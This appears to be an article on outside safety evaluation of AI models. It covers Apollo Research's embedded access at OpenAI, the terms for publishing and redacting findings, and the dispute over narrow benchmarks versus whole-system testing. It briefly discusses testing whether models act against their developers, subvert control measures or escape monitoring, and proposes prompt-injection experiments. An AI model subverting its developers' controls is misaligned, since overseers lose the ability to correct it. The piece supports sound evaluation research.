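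Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it provides less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same complaint.

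OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay keeps attackers from exploiting a published weakness before it is fixed. But by the time the result is published, the tested model may no longer exist, in which case other researchers cannot check the result.

This access lets evaluators study fixed versions of the model and see its reasoning and training records, which removes some of the obstacles to reproducing results, at least for the evaluators. It helps less with studying attacks by outsiders, because OpenAI's first assessments mainly concern whether models work against their developers and whether the company's monitoring would detect this. Access also doesn't settle what counts as a failure.

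### A narrower problem or better measurement

Rando, Schwinn and their colleagues think progress requires narrower problems, because more labels and access cannot help when nobody agrees on what to measure. Those who want to study whole systems reply that serious failures often arise from how a model, its tools and its monitoring interact, and that a narrow test leaves out most of these interactions.

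Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a position between these, proposing that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that strong testing does not get a model to subvert its developers' controls. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, but failing to find one would not prove it.

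The disagreement rests on whether results on narrow problems predict results on broad ones, which researchers could test directly. Using fixed versions of several models, they could let skilled attackers adapt to each of a range of defences, then rank the defences by how well they protect a hidden key. They could also rank the same defences by how often people judge that an attack on the full system caused real harm. If the two rankings largely agree, narrow problems are a cheap way to make progress. If they don't, the money would be better spent on human labels and outside access.

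Prompt injection is a good place to start, because a program can check whether an agent took a forbidden action even when the attacker can write anything.
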